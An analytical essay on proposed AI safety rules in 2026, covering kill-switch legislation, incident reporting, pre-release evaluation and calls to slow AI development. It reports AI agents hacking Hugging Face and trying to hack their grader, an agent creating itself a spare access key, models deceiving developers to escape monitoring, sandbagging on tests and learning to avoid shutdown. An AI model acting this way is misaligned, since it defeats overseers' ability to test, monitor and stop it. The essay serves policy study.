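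A law of the kind Smith asked for would go beyond these arrangements by covering systems outside Europe's high-risk list and penalising companies that had no working brake. It could also replace improvised orders like the one in June with a published procedure. The closest U.S. proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. Smith does not mention it in his reported October statements.

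The bill described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI Systems* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could also order a slowdown or shutdown, a power that Smith left out of his call.

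A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from a system. For one that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, two months of fines at that rate would equal about nine days' revenue. The department could also ask the attorney general to go to court, which would probably worry the larger company more than the fine.

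#### The covered systems

The bill covers systems that would cost over $100 million to develop at US cloud-computing prices, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. Smith's BBC proposal depends instead on what a system controls, so it would require a brake on a water utility's control system that cost $5 million to train, which the bill would not. A popular writing assistant might need a brake only under the bill. A law could apply both tests, with stricter duties for systems that meet both.

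A new model earned nothing the previous year, so under the revenue test the company could argue that the model is exempt for its first months on the market, when people know least about it. Homeland Security could prevent this by treating successive models as the same technology, and the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

#### The trigger

Under the bill, the government may order a stop once it determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding actions from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The government wouldn't have to wait for deaths. But the last category is so broad that it might cover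 an AI agent that processes invoices and made itself a spare access key, and officials would have a lot of discretion over which cases to pursue.

Lieu's bill doesn't count incidents during structured testing, which is a serious gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) notes that the breach at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Lieu's lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place "in a controlled environment", and that an agent inside another company's computers has left that environment. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The bill could more simply say that the exception ends when a system affects anyone outside the test.

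#### The time allowed

The bill requires a company to preserve evidence, notify users and confirm that it has obeyed "as soon as practicable", but it sets no limit in minutes or hours for the stop itself. A single limit would be difficult to choose because a developer can refuse an office agent's requests within seconds, whereas a grid operator may need much longer to hand over to a simpler controller. The law could set a short limit for blocking new harmful actions and a longer one for reaching a safe state, and vary both by type of system.

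The bill tells Homeland Security to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and measures milder than a shutdown, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving the work to a backup. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that businesses might still worry about continuity. The bill would reassure them more if it required a tested backup instead of only telling officials to consider using one.

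#### Proof by testing

A company could truthfully say that it has a shutdown command without knowing whether the command works in an emergency. The bill provides for an audit after the government has ordered a stop, which is late to discover a fault. It also calls for voluntary standards on shutting systems down. Smith went further in his 2023 Senate testimony, proposing that organisations using AI be required to prove they could operate the brake.

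The law would need to specify how many tests are enough. If a brake works in 30 out of 30 tests, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 10 per cent of the time. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 300 tests without a failure. These figures assume that the tests resemble real emergencies, so some should take place at busy times and without warning to staff. The company should also repeat the tests after a major change to the model or the software around it.

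#### Liability for a mistaken stop

Suppose an alarm means there is a 10 per cent chance that a factory's AI system is about to cause £50 million of damage, and stopping the system would cost £2 million. The expected damage is £5 million, so the factory should stop the system. But if the factory would have to pay only £10 million of the damage, with the rest falling on its neighbours, its own expected loss from carrying on is £1 million, so it saves money on average by ignoring the alarm. Making the factory liable for all the damage would remove this incentive.

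The incentive gets worse if customers can sue over a stop that turns out to be unnecessary. A law could protect a company that stops a system in good faith but hold it liable if it ignored a credible warning or never tested its fallback. Existing law gives companies little guidance. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

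A government that orders a mistaken stop has the opposite incentive, because other people bear the losses. The AI Kill Switch Act provides no compensation to the company or its customers. A company has 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider and must keep the system off in the meantime. The department then has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Compensation for clear mistakes would make officials more careful, though it might also make them slow to act on an uncertain but serious warning. It might be fairer to pay customers for losses after the first few days, so that officials could stop a system at once but would have a reason to review the order quickly.

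Congress may not settle this soon. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wanted it passed before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has called consensus on the subject "elusive". A narrower federal proposal from OpenAI would require developers to submit new models for government testing, but the testers could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

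## Incident reports, notice to victims and independent testing

Smith told the BBC he wanted more than OpenAI's proposal would provide. He wanted government evaluators to approve frontier models before release. Along with the emergency brake, he wanted companies to have to write incident reports, and victims to have to be told when a rogue AI agent broke into their systems.

*Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (Geo News, 2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, puts "victim" and "incident reports" in quotation marks, which suggests the words are Smith's own. *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft's Brad Smith tells the BBC* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Smith wanted victims to be told when agents "break loose" and enter their systems, as already happens after a data breach.

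The reports differ on testing. Geo News mentions "independent evaluators able to vet new developments", whereas Constantin describes government evaluators who sign off models. Requiring sign-off would let evaluators prevent a model's release, while vetting may only mean giving an opinion. Constantin's version is probably closer to what Smith meant, because Smith compared the process with the certification of passenger aircraft, which can't carry passengers until they are certified.

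None of the reports names the authority that would receive the incident reports, or gives a deadline. It is also unclear whether Smith repeated these two duties in Dublin. The News International calls the brake the first of Microsoft's recommendations but doesn't list the others.

### Before, during and after a stop

Suppose a software company's coding agent finds a password in an old file and uses it to enter a medical supplier's network. Testing before release might have shown that the model tends to use any password it finds. The company could then have blocked that action or set an alarm for it. Evaluators could also test the brake while the model is partway through a long task.

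During the incident, the supplier may notice an intruder without knowing whose it is, while the software company may know that its agent has misbehaved but not what it changed in the supplier's network. If the software company stops the agent and tells nobody, the password still works and any account the agent created stays open. Once notified, the supplier can change the password and close the account. The supplier also needs a way to reach the software company, since the supplier may be the first to see that the agent needs stopping.

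An incident report lets other companies using the same model search their own records for similar behaviour. It could also state how long people took to detect the problem, decide to stop the system and then stop it. Regulators could use these times to see which steps are slow.

Microsoft already does some of this internally. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes an incident response programme whose findings feed into the company's governance. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company itself assesses how severe and how likely a new risk is. The framework covers large-scale risks to national security or public safety and leaves the rest to Microsoft's broader risk management, which would presumably handle a false tip to the police. That division may be sensible, but a company that assesses its own risks has a reason to understate them, and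 outsiders can't easily check its assessments.

### Milk and washing machines

Smith's argument for all three measures is a comparison. "Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI," he told the BBC, and he added that every carton of milk faces safety rules and inspection. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Milk and washing machines have to meet safety rules.
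2. AI has to meet fewer.
3. AI can do at least as much harm.
4. The methods that make those products safe can also work for AI.

Smith did not state the premise about harm in the quoted remarks, but he had hinted at it before. In Euronews' *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life* (2024), he based the same comparison on the idea that AI may be the most powerful technology in the world.

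Milk does face strict rules. Most American states follow a federal model code under which a dairy must heat milk to about 72°C for 15 seconds, or to 63°C for half an hour. Pasteurised milk may contain no more than 20,000 bacteria per millilitre. Laboratories regularly test samples from each dairy. They can also check the heating cheaply by testing for phosphatase, an enzyme in raw milk that survives slightly more heat than the dangerous bacteria do. If the enzyme is gone, the bacteria should be dead too.

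Washing machines are a weaker example for Smith because they are a poor precedent for government sign-off, the measure he called the most important. No government inspector has to approve a new model before it goes on sale in the European Union, Britain or the United States. In Europe and Britain, manufacturers assess their own machines against safety requirements and declare that the machines comply. American safety standards are largely voluntary. Washing machines are a good precedent for incident reports, because a manufacturer in the United States that learns of a seriously dangerous defect must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours.

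A safety device such as an emergency brake can create a new danger, as a sudden stop on a power grid would. In January 2020, Whirlpool began recalling up to 519,000 Hotpoint and Indesit washing machines in Britain because the door lock, which protects people from the spinning drum, could overheat and start a fire.

The claim that AI has fewer rules is roughly right for the United States if it means checks before sale, since no federal law requires a frontier model to pass a safety test. It is much less accurate for Europe, where the AI Act is long and detailed. AI companies everywhere must also obey general laws on fraud, negligence and consumer protection. An AI system that controls infrastructure could plainly do more damage than a bad carton of milk, but contaminated milk can also harm many people. In 1985, milk from one dairy near Chicago caused more than 16,000 confirmed cases of salmonella,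 even though the dairy pasteurised its milk.

In an earlier interview quoted by Windows Central, Smith said that shoppers buy milk without worrying because they know regulation provides a "safety floor". The same reasoning applies quite well to AI, because a hospital that buys an AI system can't examine a frontier model for itself any more than a shopper can test milk for bacteria, so both depend on someone else's checks.

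The methods of dairy inspection carry over less easily to AI. A dairy inspector checks for known hazards with tests that give much the same result every time, and milk that passes is the same product in every kitchen. A frontier model may write poems for one customer and pay invoices for another. Its safety depends on the tools, permissions and instructions it receives, which the customer can change after the test. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, whereas bacteria grow the same way in a laboratory as in a shop.

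Tests can also miss rare failures. A model that does something seriously harmful in one task out of a million would get through a test of 10,000 tasks without a failure 99 per cent of the time. If customers then gave it 50 million tasks a day, it would do something seriously harmful in about 50 of them. A dairy has less of this problem because contamination usually affects many cartons in a batch, so a small sample has a good chance of finding it.

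### Aircraft and medicines

Governments already regulate products far more complicated than milk. Regulators certify modern airliners, which run on millions of lines of software. They expect the manufacturer to show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which by convention means less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such a figure with well-understood physics, backup systems and limits on how pilots fly the plane, but nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model.

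Medicines are a closer match, because scientists often don't know exactly how a drug works and its effects differ from patient to patient. Regulators therefore require trials in stages, approve a drug for particular conditions and collect reports of side effects after it goes on sale. The last step matters even when the trials were thorough. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after US approval, because a later trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

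An AI regulator could copy much of this. It might approve a model for office work with limited permissions, but require more tests before anyone connected it to a water network. Approval would then mean only that evaluators had found no unacceptable danger in specified uses, which is a weaker claim than saying the model is safe. But patients usually need a doctor's prescription to get a powerful drug, while anyone with an account can put a general-purpose model to a new use. Drug trials also take years. AI developers release new models every few months, so evaluators would have to finish within weeks or end up testing models that customers had already stopped using.

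Aviation also shows why the evaluator's independence matters. The US regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Flight-control software that relied on a single sensor contributed to both crashes. If government evaluators only read test results that an AI company has selected, their approval will add little assurance that the system is safe.

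### Reporting duties already in law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all require AI companies to report some incidents. The AI Act has separate reporting duties for the most capable general-purpose models and for high-risk systems.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
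| RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, on a definition close to California's | New York State, which is setting up an AI office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
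| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, in practice from December 2027 | Developers; organisations using a system must also report incidents they find | Serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to property | National regulators | 15 days at most; 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

These laws would not cover much of what made 2026 a "sobering year". The false tip to the police killed and injured nobody, so it would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California. It is harder to say whether the July hack of Hugging Face by AI agents would count. California also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and a company's lawyers could dispute every part of that condition.

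The European code is better suited to break-ins. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. But the code is a voluntary way of complying with the Act, and the Act's duties may not cover an incident that begins while a developer is testing an unreleased model.

When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, while California's starts at discovery. A company that takes three weeks to make that determination under New York's rule could report later than one that uses all 15 days in California. A better rule would require a short first report as soon as the company has good reason to suspect an incident, and a full report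 once it has investigated.

### Telling the victims

None of the three laws requires an AI company to tell an organisation when the company's agent has broken into its systems. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, so a victim couldn't get one by asking the state. Some secrecy is reasonable because a report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed, but the victim has the greatest need to know about that weakness.

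Smith's comparison with data breaches is helpful but imperfect, because breach laws put the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data. Under European data-protection law, a clinic that loses patients' records must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours, and must also tell the patients if the risk to them is high. Every American state also has a breach-notification law. These laws don't require the intruder to tell the clinic, because the intruder is usually a criminal who wouldn't comply. A rogue AI agent's owner, however, is often an identifiable company that can find out what happened. Smith's rule would give that company a new duty to tell the clinic, which could then warn its patients sooner.

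A law would have to settle which company notifies the victim. The organisation running the agent usually has the best records, but the model's developer may spot the problem first. A workable rule would require the developer to alert that organisation at once, and the organisation to tell the victim. If the organisation didn't respond within a few hours, the developer would have to tell the victim itself.

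The notice should list the systems the agent entered, the data it copied and any accounts it created, and state whether the agent is still running. It should also give the victim the phone number of someone who can stop it. Criminals would send fake notices to trick people into revealing passwords, so companies might have to send real ones through a national cybersecurity agency. Nadella's principle of prompt disclosure is similar to Smith's rule, but it doesn't specify these details either.

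### Why Smith wants Britain to lead

Smith's main reason for choosing the United Kingdom was its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. "They are the best," he told the BBC, referring to its technical ability. His point about how Washington views London is also somewhat persuasive, since American officials may be more willing to accept test results from a British laboratory than demands from the EU.

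Smith has known the British effort since before the institute existed. In an episode of his podcast, *Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith*, with Rishi Sunak, who launched the institute as prime minister, he recalled meeting Sunak's advisers at Microsoft's headquarters before the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Microsoft also works with the institute, and in May 2026 it published a post about improving AI evaluation with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Smith therefore knows the institute first-hand, but he is also recommending his own company's partner as the leading evaluator.

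Geo News reports that the institute gets access to major developers' models before release, under voluntary agreements, and assesses the models' capabilities and risks. For instance, its researchers can check whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks and tell the developer in time to fix the problem. Developers have an incentive to cooperate because the institute may find faults they missed.

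No British law, however, requires a developer to hand over a model for testing, wait for the results or act on them. A developer can provide access too late for more than a few tests, or release the model despite a bad result. The institute also has no power to make a company report an incident or halt a running system. Parliament would have to pass a law to give it the sign-off that Smith wants. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, has left that possibility open if the present arrangements fall short, according to Geo News.

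Such a law might change how companies treat the institute. Developers may readily share an unfinished model with a laboratory that can only advise, but they would be more guarded with one that could block a release worth billions of pounds. Britain could reduce this problem by having the institute run the tests and a regulator decide whether to allow a release, though developers would still know that the regulator would receive the results.

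A British refusal would also apply only in Britain. Most frontier developers are American and could still release the model elsewhere. For the rules to be global, other governments would have to run their own tests or accept British results, as aviation authorities recognise each other's certificates. The US government has continued to act case by case. Constantin reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models.

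### Microsoft's commercial interest

Microsoft could gain from the rules its president recommends, because a legal duty to have a brake would bring customers to its software for controlling AI agents. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily. If each government evaluation cost a developer £5 million, that would be 0.01 per cent of annual sales for a company with sales of £50 billion, and 10 per cent for one with sales of £50 million.

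Suspicion of this kind is already common. Geo News notes a debate about whether AI executives who call for a slowdown have ulterior motives, such as preserving their companies' lead or heading off a government backlash. Smith did not call for a slowdown in the BBC interview, but executives could have the same motives for supporting safety rules.

The objection is weaker for sign-off than for the other measures. Training a frontier model costs so much that few small companies do it, so a rule limited to frontier models would mostly apply to Microsoft and its largest rivals. Rules on incident reports and brakes could cover many more companies. A start-up with ten employees that builds an agent on another company's model would need lawyers and engineers to meet the same duties as Microsoft. A short standard form for incident reports and a brake supplied by the model's developer would reduce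 that burden.

A proposal can also benefit its author and still be right. In the 1980s, the chemical company DuPont supported international limits on CFCs, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. DuPont was one of the largest producers of CFCs, but it was well placed to sell substitutes. The limits probably helped it against some competitors, and they protected the ozone layer. Scientists could establish that CFCs were causing the damage without trusting DuPont's motives.

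The legal text of any AI rules would provide some of the evidence. A sound rule would specify what a brake has to achieve and let a company meet that requirement with a competitor's product, free software or its own. If the text described features that only Microsoft's products had, the commercial explanation would look much stronger. Other evidence would be whether Microsoft supported sign-off for its own models on the same terms as everyone else's, published its own incidents and accepted the duty on cloud companies even when a stop cost it revenue. Its submissions to lawmakers would reveal more than Smith's interviews, because they would show which exemptions it asked for.

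Whether the rules work doesn't depend on why Microsoft or Smith wants them. Reported incidents would probably rise at first simply because companies had started reporting them, so researchers would also need figures from victims or insurers. They could then compare companies just above the threshold for the rules with similar companies just below it. If harmful break-ins fell only among the companies that had to comply, the rules would deserve support even if Microsoft made money from them. Lawmakers should change the rules if break-ins didn't fall but small competitors left the market.

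## Stopping one system and slowing the industry

None of the three measures that Smith proposed to the BBC would directly limit how fast companies develop more capable AI. The heads of several leading AI companies had called for such a limit a month before he spoke in Dublin. The two ideas are easy to confuse because journalists used the brake metaphor for both. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) is about a slowdown in development. *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (Revell, 2026) covers Smith's proposal for a brake on a running system, although the article's summary calls it "an emergency brake for developers", which sounds like a brake on development.

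### Four kinds of stopping

| Kind of stop | What it halts | What carries on | Smith's reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting a deployed system | One AI system in use, such as an invoice agent | Other customers' systems and all research | He wants rules that require a brake for this |
| Withholding a release | Public access to a new model | The developer's own use of the model, and work on the next one | He wants government evaluators to sign off frontier models, as a separate measure |
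| Pausing a training run | The training of one model | Other training, at the same company and elsewhere | No mention |
| A slowdown | Part of the progress that companies would otherwise make | The use of existing models, and research at a lower pace | In June he criticised companies that called for a treaty; nothing specific in October |

Reports of Smith's October remarks support this narrow reading of the brake. *AI Needs Safety Laws Like Washing Machines, Brad Smith* (Mills, 2026) describes brakes that can shut down rogue systems and lists evaluation before release as a separate requirement. When Smith talks about slowing AI down, he means slowing a system that is already operating, such as a grid controller.

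Government sign-off would delay releases but mostly wouldn't slow development. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and evaluators need two months to test each one. The public gets every model two months late, but still gets one every four months. Meanwhile, the company can use the unreleased model to help build its successor. Sign-off would slow development only if evaluators refused a model, or if the company needed the income from one release to pay for the next.

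Pausing a training run is technically easy, because developers regularly save copies of a model's weights and can resume from the latest one. But leaving the computers idle is expensive, so the company would probably use them to train something else. A cloud provider with Smith's second brake could presumably cut off a training run on its machines, but Smith has not proposed that, although California's SB 1047 did.

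The omission matters because a model can do damage before it is released. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July came from an internal OpenAI test. Smith's Dublin wording, "AI systems", could cover a model under test, but his narrower BBC wording usually would not.

### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay asking the industry to improve AI models more slowly. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

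In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for pacing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build the next generation, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work. Amodei accepted that the incident did little economic damage, but thought that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage.

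Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer gives an outside team ongoing access like an employee's, so that the team can check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.
- Coordination among democracies: companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
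- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who could reveal whether a company was keeping a promise to go slower but would not slow development themselves. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a halt or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposing legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

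The other companies' leaders asked for much less that Saturday. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and he said in an interview released the same day that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right". In Berkowitz's account, neither man proposed a plan or a rate of progress.

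Musk's record is a reason for caution. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That summer he launched xAI, which set out to train such systems.

### Smith's accelerator remark and Hassabis's view on pace

Smith's best-known comment on a slowdown is from June 2026, three months before these calls. He was responding to an Anthropic essay from that month, which pointed to the benefits of slowing AI development to allow more time to deal with its implications. In an interview with Axios, Smith imagined someone calling for a global treaty to slow the technology down and answered, "take your foot off the accelerator yourself if you think it's moving too fast".

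The remark is a fair test of sincerity but a weak argument against a treaty, because a company can want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows how much one of them gains.

| One company's choice | The other company slows | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 8 | 2 |
| Race | 10 | 5 |

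Each company gains more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 5 each. If both slowed, they would get 8 each. A rule that fined each company 4 for racing would reduce the payoffs in the bottom row to 6 and 1, and each would then do better by slowing, whatever its rival did. A company in this position can race and still ask for the rule without contradicting itself.

Smith could reply that such a company should at least give something up before the rule exists. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, though outsiders can't easily check what it would otherwise have earned. David Sacks, a former Trump official, made much the same challenge as Smith after the September essay. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to go first, as Berkowitz reports, and wrote that a refusal would expose their call as a "bid for regulatory capture",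 meaning an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour.

Smith's essay that June about AI and jobs contained no commitment to slow AI deployment, as The Next Web's *Microsoft’s president responds to the AI backlash with a 3,000-word essay* (2026) pointed out. This was consistent with his view that AI wasn't moving too fast. He told Axios that technology leaders tend to overestimate how quickly a technology will have its effects, and warned against policy ideas "so grandiose that the chance of them being adopted is zero".

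Hassabis, by contrast, supported slower development in principle, without committing Google DeepMind to a particular pace. On the evening of 12 September he wrote that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward" and that "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment", but that the details needed working through.

Their agreement in Dublin was therefore limited. Both men took the year's incidents seriously, and both wanted governments to act and someone to check frontier models. Hassabis had also endorsed a slowdown, but Smith is not reported to have done so in his October remarks. Smith called for urgent safety standards so that the rules would catch up with the technology, while Amodei also wanted the technology to wait for the rules. Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of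 the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The EU's postponement of its stop-button requirement to December 2027 lends some support to the comparison.

Smith's June remark also isn't reliable evidence of Microsoft's position in the autumn. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" two days after Amodei's essay. Smith may have adopted the same view by October, but he may equally have avoided the subject.

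### The case for a brake alone

The argument for stopping only faulty systems is that a model causes harm only when someone runs it and its output reaches the world. Stopping the faulty system therefore prevents further harm while letting everyone else continue to use AI.

Halting an invoice agent for an afternoon makes some of its owner's payments late, while slowing the industry delays the benefits of AI for everybody, including people who have never had a problem with it. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, a slowdown that delayed it by six months would lead to 50,000 deaths it could have prevented.

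A brake is also much easier to enforce than a slowdown. An inspector can see whether a system is off, but enforcing a slowdown requires knowing what a company's researchers are doing and how much faster they would otherwise have worked.

One reply is that some harm happens too fast for a person to react. Amodei's example is a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under remote control. He feared that within six to twelve months of September 2026, a swarm of AI agents could use one to take over the entire internet and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, but by September 2027 people will know whether AI agents have become capable of anything similar.

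Delays in stopping an agent do more harm when it has released a program that copies itself. An agent that acts at a steady rate does twice as much damage if people take twice as long to stop it. But suppose an agent plants a malicious program on one computer and the number of infected computers doubles every minute. If staff halt the agent after 127 seconds, about four computers are infected. If the alarm takes ten minutes and the halt comes after 722 seconds, more than 4,000 are infected, and the program keeps running on all of them after the agent stops. Real infections slow down as they run out of vulnerable machines, but by then halting the agent is not much use.

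Supporters of the brake can answer that they never meant it to work alone. Strict containment would keep an agent from reaching those computers, and irreversible actions could require a person's approval. This is their best reply, and it is Nadella's position. But it depends on the limits holding against models that keep getting better at finding gaps in them, and OpenAI's controls did not keep its agents away from Hugging Face. A slowdown would give engineers more time to strengthen the limits before they have to contain the next model.

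Recursive self-improvement is even harder to handle with an emergency brake, because there may be no misbehaving system to stop. If 10,000 research agents are designing a more capable model, each may be doing exactly what its developer asked, without setting off an alarm or resisting its operators. The company may still end up with a model that it doesn't understand.

Competition also weakens the brake. A company that halts a popular product for two days may lose customers to a rival that ignored the same warning sign. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls a race among unregulated companies for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". The law can require every company to stop under the same conditions, which is easier to do for a brake than for a slowdown. But a legal duty to stop still depends on somebody noticing the problem, and the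 company best placed to notice it has an incentive not to look closely.

One weakness in the case for a slowdown is that it could protect Anthropic's lead. Karpf notes that the company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. That is a good reason for governments to set the pace of AI development.

China is a more serious problem. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, but he accepted that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. If that lead is six months, any longer delay requires China's cooperation. Amodei noted in November that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but that is far short of an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

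It is also uncertain whether researchers would use the time well. Amodei answers that today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

On balance, a brake is enough for harm that people can notice in time and repair, which describes most failures of an office agent, but not for harm that spreads by itself or research that moves too fast for its supervisors to follow. Slowing the industry still can't replace a brake, because the models that misbehaved in 2026 already exist.

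### What a limit on development would have to measure

OpenAI made the most concrete proposal for a brake on development. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable.

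The proposal goes beyond stopping AI that misbehaves. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that, even with a perfectly aligned system, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The Seoul commitments had let each company choose its own thresholds. A shared limit needs a measure that is comparable across companies, is hard to fake and rises with the danger.

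OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Models in fact work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) If the words that actually follow had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

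perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gave the correct words in a three-word passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

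This number is appealing because developers can calculate it with little computation while they are still training a model, before anyone connects it to tools. It also tends to improve steadily during training, whereas a model may fail a practical task for months and then suddenly succeed. But no value of the number naturally corresponds to human ability. Language models were already better than people at guessing the next word years ago, when they were still much worse at most jobs.

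A limit on perplexity would also miss improvements from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as a program that passes its tests. This training can make an agent far better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its agents. That would be unfortunate if Max Harms is right that rewarding models for finished tasks also teaches them to avoid being shut down.

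Developers could also game the limit easily. Companies normally want their models to do well on tests, but under a limit they would gain from a bad score. A developer could add a small program that halves the probability of every word the model predicts and spreads the other half of the probability evenly over the vocabulary. This would roughly double the perplexity without changing the model's first choice of word, and the developer could remove the program after the test.

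A fixed limit on computing operations, the measure in SB 1047, allows more capable models every year because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing.

Tests of practical tasks, such as hacking a network or carrying out AI research unaided, come closer to what people are worried about. However, they take longer to run, and a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly. A combination of measures would be harder to cheat than any one of them, especially if embedded evaluators could watch the training and run the tests themselves. Unlike a regulator who received only the final number, they could find the program that spoils the perplexity score.
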